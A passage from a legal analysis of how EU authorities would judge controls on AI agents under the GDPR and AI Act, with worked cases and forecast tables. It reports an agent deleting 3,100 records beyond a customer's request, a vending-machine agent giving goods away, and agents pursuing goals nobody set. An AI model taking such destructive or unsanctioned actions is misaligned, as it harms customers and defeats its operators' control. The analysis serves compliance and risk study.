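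A fair objection is that an agent's abilities can change faster than its file is updated. Suppose the software company had replaced the underlying model a week before the attack, and the latest tests were from the month before. The test figures would then describe an agent the shop no longer used. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the whole AI Act rests on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after launch.

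The objection is right about tests of the model's behaviour, but permissions go out of date more slowly. A better model does not give an agent permission to open the sick notes, though it might help the agent reach them through another tool that nobody had thought to restrict. For this reason, Nannini and colleagues consider an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people the provider's most basic task. The provider has reason to review that inventory when the agent gets a capable new model.

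The AEPD wants supervision to be at least as automated as the processing it covers, so the shop could also speed up its testing by running its 200 test CVs automatically on the night of a model change. If the shop had not repeated the tests, the 65% confidence that it complied with Article 32 would fall to about 45%. If the software company had changed the model without telling anyone, it would bear more of the blame.

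### A customer-service agent that deletes records by mistake

The last case involves no attacker. On a Friday evening, a customer asks the furniture shop to remove an old delivery address. The shop's customer-service agent searches for the address, but the search returns every record with an empty address field, and the agent deletes all 3,100 of them. Nobody notices until Monday. The latest backup is from the Sunday before the deletion, so the shop recovers most of the data but loses five days of changes, including 140 warranty claims and 60 objections to advertising. A week later, the shop sends leaflets to people who had objected to advertising.

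The risks here are destruction and loss, not disclosure. Customers may have to prove their claims again, and some may no longer have the receipt. The likelihood of a wrongful deletion is hard to estimate. Before launch, the shop tested the agent on 500 old emails and found none. But if the agent deletes something wrongly once in 2,000 emails, there is a 78% chance that a test of 500 won't show it. At 3,000 emails a month, the shop should then expect a wrongful deletion about every three weeks.

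A test of this size therefore cannot justify unlimited deletion rights. The shop would have had a far more convincing case if it had let the agent delete only one record per email and kept deleted records recoverable for 30 days. Human approval or an automatic stop after the tenth deletion would also have prevented most of the damage.

The authority would ask for the agent's permissions, the log of its commands, the backup schedule and the date the shop last tried to restore a backup. It would also ask whether the software company delivered the product with deletion switched on. The shop would have a better explanation if it never knowingly gave the agent permission to delete than if it switched deletion on for convenience, but it should have checked the settings in either case.

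| Likely finding | Confidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The shop infringed Article 32 of the GDPR | 80% | The wording of the GDPR, and by analogy the cases on internal mistakes and excessive access |
| The software company infringed Article 32 as processor | 45% | Analogy, and the default settings |
| No authority finds a breach of the AI Act's rules on controls | 90% | The agent is outside the high-risk list |

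With daily backups, recoverable deletion and a stop after a few records, the shop would have lost an hour's work to the same mistake. Confidence that there was an infringement would then drop from 80% to about 20%, because the shop would have planned for failure and limited its effects.

The AI Act matters little here because it imposes only transparency duties for this agent. A market surveillance authority could ask whether customers knew they were writing to software, but that is unrelated to the deletion. The forecast is no higher than 90% because the authority can still examine any AI system it thinks presents a risk.

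If the agent had deleted the shop's stock lists, which contain no personal data, Article 32 would not have applied either. The shop would have suffered a costly failure of its controls, but probably no authority would have judged those controls under these two laws.

### How far do cases about intruders and employees apply?

The shop's duty under the GDPR to protect its records does not depend on an attacker. The GDPR defines a personal data breach to include "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration", and Article 32 lists the ability to restore data promptly after a technical incident among its examples of measures. In MediaMarktSaturn, which concerned an employee's mistake, the CJEU applied the same test as it had to the attack on the Bulgarian tax agency. However, most of the known security fines followed intrusions by outsiders, so they may be of little help in predicting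 how an authority would judge an agent that fails by itself.

But the wording does not specify how many mistakes are too many. For intrusions, inspectors can compare a company's defences with lists of known attacks. They have nothing as established for an agent's own mistakes, which can be strange. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic let its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude found suitable drinks suppliers, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and more oversight, and performance in its own offices improved. At the Wall Street Journal, however, the same system gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

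Few risk assessments would have predicted that an agent would buy live fish. It would be unfair to fault an organisation for not predicting a particular mistake like this, but it could have set a spending limit without predicting it. The older cases on excessive access therefore apply well to agents that fail on their own, while those on known weaknesses apply only if the agent has already made a similar mistake.

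An agent's mistake can also be harder to prove afterwards. A flaw in a database usually stays there until someone repairs it, so an inspector can check it months later, but an agent that mishandles an email may handle the same email correctly the next time. If the shop's agent makes its mistake once in 2,000 emails, the inspector could send it a hundred test emails and see nothing wrong. The log from that Friday might be the only proof of what happened, so missing logs are more damaging in a case about an agent than in many cases about intruders.

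Some companies will also object to the comparison with the disobedient employee in the *juris* case. The judgment (available on the legal database BAILII) relies partly on rules about natural persons, which do not apply directly to software.

The objection is correct but probably doesn't help the company. The court gave a separate reason, which does not mention employees: a controller avoids liability only if it proves that no breach of its own duties caused the damage. That rule applies whatever tool the controller used. If an agent is only a means of processing, as the AEPD thinks, the shop itself deleted the 3,100 records, just as it would have if it had used a badly written script.

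The company might even lose a defence it has for employees. According to Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024), a controller can at most argue that the employee acted outside their duties and on their own account, a point the *juris* case did not address. A clerk who copies customer data to sell it would be an example. A company could try to describe its agent in the same way, especially if the agent pursued a goal that nobody had given it. But the AEPD calls this misalignment and treats it as a threat the organisation has to manage. A court is also unlikely to accept that an agent can act "on its own account", because an agent has no money or legal personality, so nobody would be responsible for the damage.

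These answers concern damages claims. A fine requires intent or negligence, so a company would have a good argument against one if its agent made an unforeseeable mistake despite sensible limits.

### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

The three cases suggest some general forecasts about published decisions in the EU on an organisation's controls on its own agents. The deadline for all the forecasts is 31 December 2030. The known proceedings against Free, France Travail and Capita took between 15 months and two and a half years, so many decisions about leaks in 2028 should be public by then.

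| Forecast | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities fault excessive permissions more often than failure to block a novel attack | 90% | An equal or higher number of decisions about failure to block |
| Human approval that staff do not use, or have no time for, does not save an organisation | 80% | Authorities accept such approval as adequate in more than a quarter of the decisions that examine it |
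| An organisation that cannot show what its agent did or was allowed to do loses a close case | 75% | One decision that clears such an organisation |
| At least one authority finds an infringement over data that an agent destroyed or altered with no attacker involved | 75% | No such decision |
| The first fine for weak controls on an agent comes under the GDPR | 80% | An earlier fine under the AI Act |
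| No authority publicly finds that an agent fails the AI Act although it fully follows a cited standard | 85% | One such decision |

The forecasts on permissions and approval need at least five relevant decisions each. With fewer, they would be neither right nor wrong.

The forecast on permissions has the strongest basis in decided cases. An inspector can compare an agent's listed permissions with its task. But to fault the shop for not blocking a new trick, the authority would have to show that a suitable defence existed and that the shop should have had it. That could change if someone develops a filter that reliably stops hidden instructions. Not using the filter would then look like not installing a security update, and authorities may criticise it just as often.

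Decided cases support the forecast about approval only indirectly. The CJEU looks at a measure's practical effect, and Capita received little credit for alerts that went unanswered. But no known decision concerns an employee who approves hundreds of messages an hour, and a product inspector might be satisfied that the approval button exists and works. This is the main reason confidence in the forecast is not higher.

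Missing records will probably matter most when the other evidence is balanced. If the shop with good controls had lost its test results and alert log, an authority could not tell whether it had been careful or lucky, and would probably rule against it because the shop bears the burden of proof. The Irish Data Protection Commission's review of AI supervision has a chapter called "Good Documentation and Common Pitfalls", which suggests that the subject comes up often. This forecast could be wrong if a supplier refuses to hand over the logs and the authority blames only the supplier. It is also hard to test, because authorities publish few decisions that clear anyone.

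The forecast about failures without an attacker is based on the GDPR's wording and on how common such mistakes are likely to be. It could be wrong if regulators never hear about these cases. For example, a shop that quickly restores its records may conclude that nobody is at risk and that it has nothing to report.

The first fine will probably come under the GDPR, since data protection authorities can already act. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that the Irish authority expects more cases involving agents. If the first fine doesn't come under the GDPR, the most likely reason is a quick decision by the AI Office on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

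The forecast on standards depends mostly on the standards being late and on a new authority being cautious, since it can choose easier cases than one in which it must rebut a presumption. It would probably use its power to order changes to an agent that complies but is still a risk, which would solve the immediate problem without having to find that the provider broke the law.
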